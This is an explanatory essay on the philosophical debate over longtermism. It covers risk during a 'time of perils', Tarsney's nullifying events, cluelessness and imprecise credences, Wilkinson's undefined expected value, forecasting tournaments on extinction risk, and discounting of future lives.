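The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. If it survives this period, the danger falls to a much lower level and stays there.

Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and one in a million per century after that. If humanity survives this century, it has an 80% chance of surviving the next one and reaching safety. It would then last a million centuries on average, with 10¹⁶ lives if the population stays at 10 billion a century. Surviving this century is therefore worth about 8 × 10¹⁵ lives, and $100 spent on AI safety saves 8,000 lives. If the safe civilisation also fills the Solar System straight away, the same $100 saves 16 trillion lives, more than in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate.

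The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. This table applies Thorstad's formula to the AI safety figure, with 10 billion lives in every century and a risk of 20% until the danger passes:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 lives per $100 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
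| 0.01% | 80 | 13 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same risk on each day of this year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first person should do a great deal to get through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and should try to enjoy the time they have left.

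Pessimists need to explain why the risk would fall so far, so soon. They think it is high now because of powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad replies that they don't explain how this would reduce the risk by a factor of thousands. Humanity might become wiser by uniting, since a world government would care about a catastrophe's effects on everybody, not just on one country. But China and India each have more than 15% of the world's population, so a world government would be concerned with less than seven times as many people as either of their governments is now.

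Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument that Thorstad considers among the best. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas pessimists mostly worry about technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, because a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it. The result also depends on societies spending the best possible amount on safety, and pessimists complain that they spend far too little.

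Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the combined risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 this century. An engineered pathogen or a hostile AI could probably reach Mars. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, since a threat would take years to reach them, but we probably won't have them for many millennia, and the argument fails if the dangerous period lasts that long.

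Thorstad leaves out the argument that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk. He says this argument raises too many questions to settle in a paper. The omission is serious because Greaves and MacAskill rely on a similar possibility when they argue that a superintelligence's rule could last as long as civilisation itself. Thorstad's objections are good reasons not to assume that the risk will fall, but they don't show that it will stay high.

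### Other catastrophes and smaller populations

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies the same ideas to published estimates. Bostrom had calculated that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over the next billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. This treats the reduction as a 1 in 100 million chance that humanity survives the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. But humanity would have even that small a chance only if the risk in each century were below about two in a million. If the risk per century is now 15% or 20%, it would have to fall by a factor of roughly 100,000 and stay that low. People alive today may be able to change the risk in their own century, but they have little control over the risk in later ones.

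Another mistake is to forget that if humanity survives a pandemic, something else, such as a nuclear war, could still wipe it out. In estimating the value of pandemic preparedness, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years and that the $250 billion would lower the biological risk in every century. Using one of their three methods of estimating that risk, they put the cost of saving a year of life at $18 to $50. Thorstad recalculates it with a total extinction risk of 20% a century and gets $7,100 to $20,000, or $35,000 to $100,000 if the spending lowers the biological risk only in this century. Charities working on global health can save a year of life for about $100.

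If the effect is limited to this century and the total risk is 20%, even the method with the highest estimate of biological risk gives a cost of at least $250 per year of life. If the total risk is 1%, the cost under that method falls below the $100 benchmark, but the costs under the other two still don't.

The third mistake is to count how many people a region of space could support, as Greaves and MacAskill do in their larger figures, rather than how many are likely to live there. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then decline. In a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. With 30 billion future lives, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.03 lives, barely more than if it were spent on bednets,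 and with 20 billion it saves fewer.

Groups with high birth rates could make up more and more of the population and eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size, and that the process would take centuries. These are reasons to doubt a quick recovery, but a projection of current trends is weak evidence about the next million years. It also covers only human births, and Thorstad points out that digital minds designed to value expansion might come much closer to filling the available space than humans would.

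### Events that cancel the effect

Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks how predictable the far future has to be for longtermism to be true. He imagines a foundation choosing between two ways to spend $1 million. It can fund public health in poor countries and gain about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, each equal to one year of life in full health), or it can try to make humanity more likely to survive the next thousand years.

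Tarsney uses a deliberately low estimate of the second option's effect. He supposes that if everyone spent all their working time for a thousand years on preventing extinction, they would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Greaves and MacAskill assume an effect 500,000 times larger for the same amount spent on AI safety.

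The benefit lasts until some later event makes it irrelevant. Humanity might die out anyway. Or, if humanity had not been saved, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. Saving humanity would then no longer affect whether a civilisation exists. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events and assumes that, from a thousand years in the future, they happen at a constant rate of r per year. The chance that the benefit remains after t more years is then e⁻ʳᵗ, and it lasts another 1/r years on average.

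Suppose first that people never leave the Earth and continue to produce 6 billion QALYs a year. The foundation's grant is then worth 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion, or 0.00012 QALYs, for each year its effect lasts. To be worth 10,000 QALYs, the effect must last more than 80 million years on average, so r must be below 0.000000012 a year, or about one in 800,000 per century. Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might alone be higher than that.

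In his other model, people begin to settle the stars a thousand years from now and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. He assumes that each star adds 300 million QALYs a year. The expected value of the grant is

p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ × n(t)) × e⁻ʳᵗ dt,

where p is the change in the probability of survival, vₑ is the yearly value of life on Earth, vₛ is the yearly value added by each star, and n(t) is the number of stars people have reached after t years. The table gives the value of the grant as a multiple of what the same money would achieve in public health.

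| Nullifying events per year | If people stay on Earth | If people settle the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 4.4 trillion |

With space settlement, the grant does more good than public health if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. Tarsney considers this plausible but not obvious. Over much of the range, making the effect last ten times as long makes it about 10,000 times as valuable, because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time.

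Thorstad objects that settlers would not move on to the next star immediately. He supposes that a colony takes a thousand years to become so crowded that people want to leave, and that the next star is five light-years away. Settlement then spreads at 0.5% of the speed of light, and r must be below 0.0000145 a year, a little over a tenth of the previous limit.

The Earthbound result depends heavily on how much the money achieves. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in 10 billion, and the Solar System came to support 100 times as much value as the Earth does now, the grant would be the better choice as long as r was below 0.006 a year, which means an effect lasting more than about 170 years on average.

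Tarsney uses extinction as his example because it is the easiest to quantify, but the model applies to any attempt to put the world into a better state that will last. The benefit of preventing a regime that causes astronomical suffering ends when that regime would have collapsed anyway, or when a similar one takes power. A reform of institutions or values may be easy to undo, or might have happened later anyway. Tarsney suggests that preventing extinction could therefore be worth more than such reforms. He also thinks we may have reason to care much more about the next few thousand or million years than about the billions after that. If r is 1 in 100,000, nearly all of the grant's expected value comes within the next one or two million years.

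### Small credences in very large futures

The thresholds above assume that we know which model is right and how often nullifying events happen. We don't, and Tarsney thinks this uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism. He suggests that it would be overconfident to assign a probability below one in a thousand to either space settlement or, given settlement, a value of r no higher than one in a million. At those minimum probabilities, the chance that both hold is one in a million. The grant would then be worth 47 million times as much as public health, so this possibility alone makes it 47 times as good in expectation.

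He also considers a future in which people surround stars with computers that each run the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives at a time. If you give this a one-in-a-million chance, on top of the other two assumptions, the grant is worth more than 100 billion times as much as public health. Almost all of that value comes from futures with a combined probability of one in a trillion. The chance that the grant both makes the difference and leads to such a future is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Thornley notes that someone who distrusts expected value at such odds might not see this as a victory for longtermism.

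With less cautious figures, the probabilities needn't be so small. Tarsney mentions that $1 million might raise the chance of survival by one in 10 million, and that settlement, long-lasting civilisations and very large populations might each be more likely than not. On those figures, you would have to ignore outcomes with a total probability of perhaps one in 100 million to reverse the result.

The same reasoning applies to the time of perils. Thorstad accepts that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance that a strong version of it is true gives existential risk reduction astronomical value. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, whatever the other 99% of plausible models imply. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar argument from a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people.

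Thorstad replies in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that they have given no evidence for these probabilities. The version of the time of perils that produces the largest numbers requires the risk to be very high now, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low for a million or even a billion years. He doesn't think it's obvious that all of this together has even a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of being true, let alone 1%. Anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for a very long time, and most of them must be extremely improbable because they contradict one another.

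He adds that each time longtermists give this reply, they rely on a small probability, which lowers the expected value of their preferred option. If they do this for the time of perils, the size of future populations and disputed moral principles, the reductions multiply together.

The credence a longtermist needs in a safer future depends on the size of the later population. Take the earlier example, with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of one in a million. If the population stays at 10 billion lives a century, pandemic preparedness is as good as bednets if you give this scenario a credence of about 2%. If people also fill the Solar System as soon as the danger is over, a credence of about one in 100 billion is enough. Thorstad's demand for evidence is therefore a strong objection to someone who expects humanity to stay on Earth, but to defeat the version with space settlement,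 he has to defend a very low probability himself.

Chappell, commenting on the post, says that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default. Chappell finds it extreme to be nearly certain that people won't settle other star systems within the next two thousand years. There is no agreed way to resolve such disagreements. In the published version of his paper, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney reports that an anonymous reviewer might put the chance of stars surrounded by computers as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney considers this estimate overconfident, but admits that the evidence doesn't clearly rule it out.

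## Whether the probabilities can be known well enough

The calculations so far assume that the donor's gift lowers the probability of catastrophe, even if only slightly. But the gift might raise it. In that case d is negative, and the size of the future makes the expected harm as large as the expected benefit would have been. Some critics doubt that anyone can tell whether harm or benefit is more likely. Others accept that people can make estimates but doubt that the estimates are good enough to act on.

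### Unforeseeable effects

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we are clueless about which acts have the best consequences, because most of them lie in a future we know nothing about. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates this with the story of Johann Kühberger, a musician at Passau cathedral, who told a colleague that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. If this is true, a good deed led to millions of deaths. So did every earlier act that made the rescue possible, including Kühberger's parents' decision to have a child when they did.

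Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that this worry is overblown for ordinary choices. Someone who sees a child drowning has no more reason to think that saving him will lead to a tyranny than that letting him drown will. If each choice has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to 50 million deaths, that chance adds 0.05 expected deaths to both, and the two cancel. The actual long-run effects may be huge, but the expected difference between the choices is still the one life that the rescuer can foresee saving.

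Greaves distinguishes these simple cases from complex ones, in which we have particular reasons to expect good long-run effects and other reasons to expect bad ones, but don't know how to weigh them. For example, saving children's lives with bednets might increase the population, or might reduce it, because parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Studies disagree about which effect is larger. A larger population would put more strain on the environment but might also produce more inventions. Privately funded bednets might also have political effects, since they take over work that local health services could do.

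In the simple case, the unknown effects cancel because anything that might follow from one choice is equally likely to follow from the other. The considerations about bednets don't pair up like this. There is no reason for the evidence on family size to be exactly as strong as the evidence on invention, or for the two to point in opposite directions by the same amount.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that simple cluelessness doesn't threaten longtermism. Research on AI safety is meant to make AI safer, and they think it would be too pessimistic to insist that such research is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. This is a good answer to Lenman, but it doesn't settle whether AI safety is a case of complex cluelessness. The research might, for example, help companies build more powerful systems sooner, and it is hard to say how much weight to give that possibility.

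### Sets of probabilities

A person in a complex case could still choose one precise probability for each outcome and calculate the expected value. Some philosophers think the evidence doesn't support that much precision. They instead represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a precise probability to every possibility. If some functions in the set give rain tomorrow a probability of 30%, others 60%, and the rest fall in between, the person's credence in rain is the whole range from 30% to 60%.

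Suppose the donor thinks that her $10,000 gift to AI safety has between a 1 and a 3 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction. She also thinks it has between a 0.5 and a 2 in 10 billion chance of causing an extinction that would not otherwise happen. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, the expected number of lives saved depends on which probabilities she uses:

| Chance of preventing extinction | If the chance of causing it is 0.5 in 10 billion | If the chance of causing it is 2 in 10 billion |
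|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 5,000 | −10,000 |
| 3 in 10 billion | 25,000 | 10,000 |

If her set contains all these combinations, the expected value of her gift could be positive or negative. A larger future doesn't resolve this, because with 10²⁴ lives at stake, the expected value ranges from a loss of 100 trillion lives to a gain of 250 trillion. If she had to use the midpoint of each range, she would expect to save 7,500 lives and would give the money to AI safety. But she can hold a set of probabilities without treating the midpoint as her best estimate.

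She therefore needs another way to decide. Mogensen considers the maximality rule, under which you prefer one option to another only if every probability function in your set gives it a higher expected value. You may choose any option unless you prefer another to it. If we ignore the bednets' long-run effects, the donor may give either to bednets, which would save 2.5 lives, or to AI safety. She could still choose either if she learned that bednets would save 3.5 lives, so she doesn't consider the two equally good. If she did, the extra life would make her prefer bednets.

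Mogensen applies the rule to two charities that seem easy to compare. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation gives out bednets, which save a young child's life for less than that. Saving a life is better than granting a wish if all else is equal, but the long-run effects may differ. Bednets may slightly change the population, the environment and the pace of invention, which may in turn change the risk of extinction. On Bostrom's figures, changing that risk by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point matters far more than any number of lives the donor could save directly. If the bednets' long-run effects are worse under at least one probability function in her set, she need not prefer the malaria charity, though she need not prefer Make-A-Wish either.

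This argument uses longtermists' own premise that most of an act's expected value comes from the far future. It also applies to work aimed at the far future. Mogensen doubts that the maximality rule would require an impartial donor to choose such work, since we have no good evidence that it achieves its long-run aims and can't observe the results.

Mogensen admits that nobody has proved that a rational person's probabilities must be this spread out, and relies largely on intuition for this step. Mogensen claims that we lack a convincing decision theory that supports the usual rankings of charities without understating our uncertainty, but does not reject those rankings or insist that the maximality rule is correct.

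A serious drawback of the rule is that it permits you to pass up a certain gain. Suppose your credence in some claim ranges from 20% to 80%. One bet pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But the first bet has an expected loss of $5 at a credence of 80%, and the second has the same expected loss at 20%, so the rule permits you to refuse each of them, even if you know in advance that you will be offered both. Adam Elga used a case like this to argue that credences should be precise. A defender of the rule has to say that each refusal can be rational even if the two together are not.

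Other rules for sets of probabilities have different problems. Under one, you compare only the lowest expected value of each option. In the table above, the lowest value for AI safety is a loss of 10,000 lives, so the donor would choose bednets if she ignored their long-run effects. Mogensen objects that rationality may allow such pessimism but surely does not require it. Another rule permits any option that is best according to at least one probability function. This might rule out Make-A-Wish when there are more charities. For instance, if bednets are harmful because they increase the population, supporting family planning may be better than granting a wish. But this rule agrees with the maximality rule when there are only two options.

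Greaves and MacAskill take no position on whether credences may be imprecise. They reply that no reasonable set of probability functions would include one as pessimistic as their earlier example of 0.001 lives per $100, but they are more confident that nobody should rely on such a function alone. Their remark about backfiring is a weaker reply to imprecise credences than to Lenman, because under the maximality rule the donor only has to include one probability function on which AI safety work does more harm than good. She doesn't have to insist that the work is as likely to do harm as good.

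Someone might avoid options whose probabilities are unclear. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are betting on. Likewise, a donor might favour bednets because their effects are better known from trials.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that an altruist should care about uncertainty in how the world goes, not in the difference she makes herself. Suppose you will already receive $100 if the ball drawn from the second urn is red. You can also pick either urn and win $100 if its ball is black. Picking the second urn guarantees you $100 in total, although the odds of that bet alone are unclear. The risk of extinction is already very unclear, and they see no reason to think that preparing for pandemics makes it more so. They also consider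 aversion to unclear odds irrational, though some philosophers defend it.

### Possibilities nobody has considered

Even a set of probabilities covers only the possibilities a person has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who probably wouldn't have considered the benefits of science or of bringing about the scientific and industrial revolutions sooner. They might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. People today may be missing something equally important.

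Greaves and MacAskill give three reasons to think that being unaware of some possibilities doesn't undermine expected value reasoning. First, failing to distinguish between possibilities is like lacking any other information, and an act can be reasonable even if more information would have changed the decision. Second, we can include a catch-all possibility in our calculations, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of". Third, although the best option may be one that nobody has considered, their argument only needs one far-future option that is much better than bednets.

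The third reason answers the worry that we have missed better options, but not the worry that we have misjudged the ones we know about. The medieval longtermists overlooked science, and what they would probably have done instead looks badly misguided today. The donor also has to give the catch-all some weight. Suppose her gift lowers the risks she has considered by 1 in 10 billion but raises the risk of equally bad catastrophes she hasn't considered by 2 in 10 billion. The gift then does more expected harm than good. She would need to estimate this second effect without knowing what the catastrophes are.

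DiGiovanni (2025) makes this objection in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. An impartial altruist cares about effects across the whole future, so a great deal depends on possibilities that nobody can yet describe. DiGiovanni argues that we can't trust our intuitions to account for them precisely enough. In this view, expected value must include these possibilities, which makes it too imprecise for us to judge one strategy better than another. We can't assume that the unknown effects cancel out, though they need not be bad on balance.

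If DiGiovanni is right, impartial altruism gives a donor no reason to favor either bednets or AI safety over the other. She would have to decide on some other basis, such as a special concern for people she can identify or for effects she can foresee.

People who think that credences should be precise can resist this conclusion, because they will always have some estimate of the unknown effects, however uncertain. Those who accept imprecision still need to explain how much of it makes comparison impossible. A doctor makes decisions without knowing every consequence, yet we trust her judgement that a treatment will help. DiGiovanni's argument requires a relevant difference between her decision and a donor's. The doctor can learn from the results of many similar treatments, while nobody has seen how an attempt to protect the far future turned out. That is a good reason to have much wider uncertainty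 about the far future, but it doesn't prove that the uncertainty is wide enough to rule out every comparison.

### A future with no expected value

Even a precise probability for every outcome might not be enough. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined, even if every possible future has a finite value.

The Pasadena game shows how this can happen. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. You gain 2 units of value if this takes one toss, lose 2 if it takes two, gain 8/3 if it takes three, lose 4 if it takes four, and so on. If it takes n tosses, the amount is 2ⁿ/n, which is a gain when n is odd and a loss when n is even. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives

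1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − ….

Added in this order, the terms approach about 0.69. If you instead add one gain and then two losses each time, you get

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …,

which approaches only about 0.35. With the right order you can reach any total you like. The order in which you list the outcomes can't affect how good the game is, so the game has no expected value. (The St. Petersburg gamble is different, because its expected value is infinite whatever the order.)

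Wilkinson argues that the far future could resemble this game. People might spread into settlements so far apart that no single disaster could reach them all. If each settlement is at least as likely to found another as to die out, extremely large populations are not very improbable. In Wilkinson's simplified model, the chance that the total value exceeds some very large figure falls only about tenfold when the figure is made 100 times larger. The largest futures therefore add more and more to the expected value, without limit. If the average life might be either good or miserable, the positive and negative contributions are both unlimited, and they have no definite sum.

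If the model has any probability above zero, the future as a whole has no expected value, and expected value theory can't rank any two options. It doesn't even imply that two breakfast cereals with the same effects on the world are equally good. Wilkinson argues that we aren't certain that physics rules out endless growth, or that some disaster could strike every settlement at once, so neither objection reduces the model's probability to zero.

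This reply depends on giving weight to arbitrarily small probabilities. Tail discounting, or a utility function with upper and lower limits, removes the problem because the most extreme futures no longer dominate the calculation. Wilkinson acknowledges that this is a surprising argument for being sensitive to risk, but looks for a way to keep counting every unit of value equally.

The proposed repair, called Invariant Value Theory, compares two options percentile by percentile. You rank each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, then compare the two medians, the two 90th percentiles, and so on. You add up the differences, weighted by probability, but leave out a small share at each end, and see what number the total approaches as that share shrinks to zero. For example, saving a life today without changing anything else adds one life at every percentile, so the total approaches one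 life and saving the life is better. Unlike tail discounting, this method doesn't permanently ignore any share of the outcomes.

The repair also implies that, if the future follows Wilkinson's model and is more likely to be good than bad, the value of slightly reducing the risk of extinction grows without limit as the share left out shrinks. Even the smallest reduction is then infinitely better than any finite benefit today. If the future is more likely to be bad, increasing the risk is infinitely better instead. Slightly raising the chance that future lives are good on average is also infinitely better than any finite benefit today.

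Wilkinson regards this as a stronger case for longtermism. Someone who already finds fanaticism hard to accept could equally see it as a reason to reject the underlying assumptions. The repair also makes imprecise credences more troublesome. If the future is probably good on some probability functions in the donor's set and probably bad on others, the theory implies opposite and infinitely strong verdicts on whether to prevent extinction.

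### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Estimates can mislead a donor even when they are right on average. Suppose ten projects would each save exactly 10 lives, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 lives. The highest estimate will be about 13 on average. If the standard deviation is 10 lives, the highest will be about 25. A donor who chooses the project with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, and more so when the estimates are noisier. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

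The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar projects, and to move the noisier estimates further. If the true results of the projects follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the errors follow one with standard deviation e, the corrected figure is

average + s²/(s² + e²) × (estimate − average).

Suppose projects of some kind save 10 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and one of them is estimated to save 100. The corrected figure is 82 lives if the errors in such estimates have a standard deviation of 5, but only 19 if they have a standard deviation of 30.

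The estimate for AI safety is an obvious candidate for a large correction, because it is so high and has so little evidence behind it. Bednets are also in the comparison because of a high estimate, but they have been tested in trials, so the errors in their estimate should be smaller.

It is hard to decide what average to use and how much projects really vary. If their value follows a bell curve, extreme results are almost impossible. If a few projects are thousands of times better than the rest, as longtermists believe, a very high estimate is more likely to be true and needs less correction. For AI safety to be no better than bednets, its estimated value would have to be 4,000 times too high if there are 10¹⁴ future lives, which is much easier to believe than the 40 trillion times required if there are 10²⁴.

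### What forecasters expect

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against past cases, but we can measure how much informed people disagree. The best-known attempt was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

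Participants could earn money by persuading others, yet few changed their minds, even among the most active. Several later blamed the format. Feedback could take more than a week to arrive, and one participant wanted live calls instead of written comments. The experts may also not have been typical of their fields, since about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

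More worryingly, when the researchers surveyed the public and asked for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. An institute employee thought the wording probably had less effect on the tournament's participants, who either had considered the subject before or were used to working with probabilities. But if the wording of a question can change an answer that much, people's stated probabilities may be poor evidence of what they believe about very rare events.

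The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for its project *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group, all experts, gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants' short-term predictions from 2022 with what happened on the first 38 questions to be settled. People who did well on these questions were no more likely than others to hold any particular view about the long-term risks, so these results don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance,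 and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

The two groups have since moved closer together on a related question. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap. The question was about AI's importance, not its danger, and the forecasts may have changed more because of nine months of progress in AI than because of anyone's arguments.

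A forecast can depend heavily on its assumptions. In this panel's latest survey on catastrophic risk, from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). These figures are for the death of more than a tenth of humanity, so they are weak evidence of how likely extinction is.

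Better forecasters may not solve the problem soon. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard where AI systems estimate catastrophic risks. These systems' record on ordinary questions is better evidence than most human experts can offer, but nobody can yet test their forecasts of extinction.

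The disagreement about the size of the risk weakens the longtermist argument less than it might seem to, because Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 0.1% for AI is already slightly below the sceptical group's. But we can't work out from a forecast of the total risk how much of it $1 billion would remove, or whether spending the money would make a catastrophe more likely.

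## Whether future people count as much as present people

A donor who knew exactly how much her gift lowered the risk of catastrophe would still have to decide how much each life it might save should count. The calculations so far have given a life a million years from now the same weight as a present one. Pure time preference would give the future life less weight only because it comes later. The question is about when people live, not whether they will exist.

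Economists usually express pure time preference as a yearly rate. At 1% a year, a life t years from now counts for 1/1.01ᵗ as much as a present one, which is 37% after 100 years and about 0.7% after 500. If the population stays the same size, all future years together count for as much as 100 present years (1/0.01), even if humanity lasts forever.

### The case for equal weight

Sidgwick thought we should ignore when people live because timing cannot affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination (quoted in Lloyd 2021, *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*). Opponents of utilitarianism often agree. John Rawls saw no grounds for pure time preference, and the political philosopher Simon Caney argues that when people live does not affect how deserving they are or how pressing their needs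 are.

Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. If you shoot an arrow into a distant wood and wound someone, the victim's being far away doesn't excuse you. Parfit thought the victim's living far in the future wouldn't excuse you either. The philosopher Gregory Kavka likewise argued that where people live doesn't affect their claim to our help, and asked why it should matter when they live.

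Greaves and colleagues give a case in which you can save either one person from torture ten years from now or two people a hundred years from now. They think you clearly should save the two. But if you discount future wellbeing by 1% a year, you should save the one, because the two later victims together count for 0.74 of a present person and the earlier one counts for 0.91. The results are even harder to accept over longer periods. At the same rate, saving one person today would be better than saving a billion people about 2,100 years from now.

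### The parts of the discount rate

Governments do discount future costs and benefits, but mostly for other reasons. The formula that economists use most often comes from Ramsey's 1928 paper:

r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the yearly discount rate on consumption, meaning goods and services, and δ is the rate of pure time preference. g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. In that case, if consumption per person grows by 2% a year, a society with no pure time preference should still discount money at 2% a year, because its descendants will be richer and need the money less.

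This reason applies to money but not to lives. Greaves and colleagues point out that joy and sadness, unlike pounds, don't lose value as people have more of them. A donor who expects people to be ten times richer in 200 years has a reason not to save money for them, but their wealth is no reason to care less about whether they are tortured or killed.

Some economists also use δ to allow for the chance that no one will be there to benefit. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate change for the British government, set δ at 0.1% a year for this reason alone, while William Nordhaus used 1.5%. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen traces their dispute over how fast to cut emissions mainly to their views on discounting. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives Stern's total discount rate as 1.4% and Nordhaus's as 4.5%. Damage of £1 million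 in a hundred years is worth about £250,000 today at Stern's rate and about £12,000 at Nordhaus's.

The chance of extinction is a good reason to expect fewer future lives, but it doesn't make each life less important. A constant risk of 0.1% a year is about 10% a century, and Thorstad's example of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year. If the donor has already used this risk to estimate how many people will live, she would count it twice if she also discounted their lives for it. If she expects the risk to fall after the time of perils, the part of her discount rate that reflects it should fall too.

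### What a small rate does to the argument

The table shows how much pure time preference reduces the value of the future if 100 million people are born each year (10 billion a century). The last column uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $100 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion.

| Pure time preference per year | Weight of a life 500 years away | Value of all future years, in present years | Future lives saved per $100 of AI safety |
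|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61% | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.5% | 8% | 200 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1.5% | 0.06% | 67 | 0.007 |

The same money spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives. Preventing extinction would also save the roughly eight billion people already alive, which adds about 0.008 to each figure in the last column. With them included, AI safety spending saves more lives than bednets only if the discount rate is below about 0.6%. Even at 0.1%, it saves only about four times as many, compared with 4,000 times as many on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate with no discounting.

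At a discount rate of 1% a year, strong longtermism fails even more clearly. The next hundred years are worth 63 present years, and everything after that is worth 37. Most of the benefit of preventing extinction would lie in the near future, so the far-future benefits could not be many times larger than the near-future ones.

Space settlement doesn't help if it comes late enough, because the weight of each life shrinks faster than a population spreading through space can grow. Suppose people fill the Solar System 5,000 years from now, with 10 quintillion (10¹⁹) lives a century, Greaves and MacAskill's rounded figure. At a discount rate of 1% a year, all the lives lived there from then on would together count for about a four-hundredth of one present life. If people fill it in 500 years instead, those lives would count for about 7 × 10¹⁶ present lives, and AI safety would once again be far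 better than bednets. At this rate, AI safety stops being better if settlement takes more than about 2,000 years. A small positive rate therefore defeats an argument based on how long humanity might last, but not one based on enormous populations that might exist soon.

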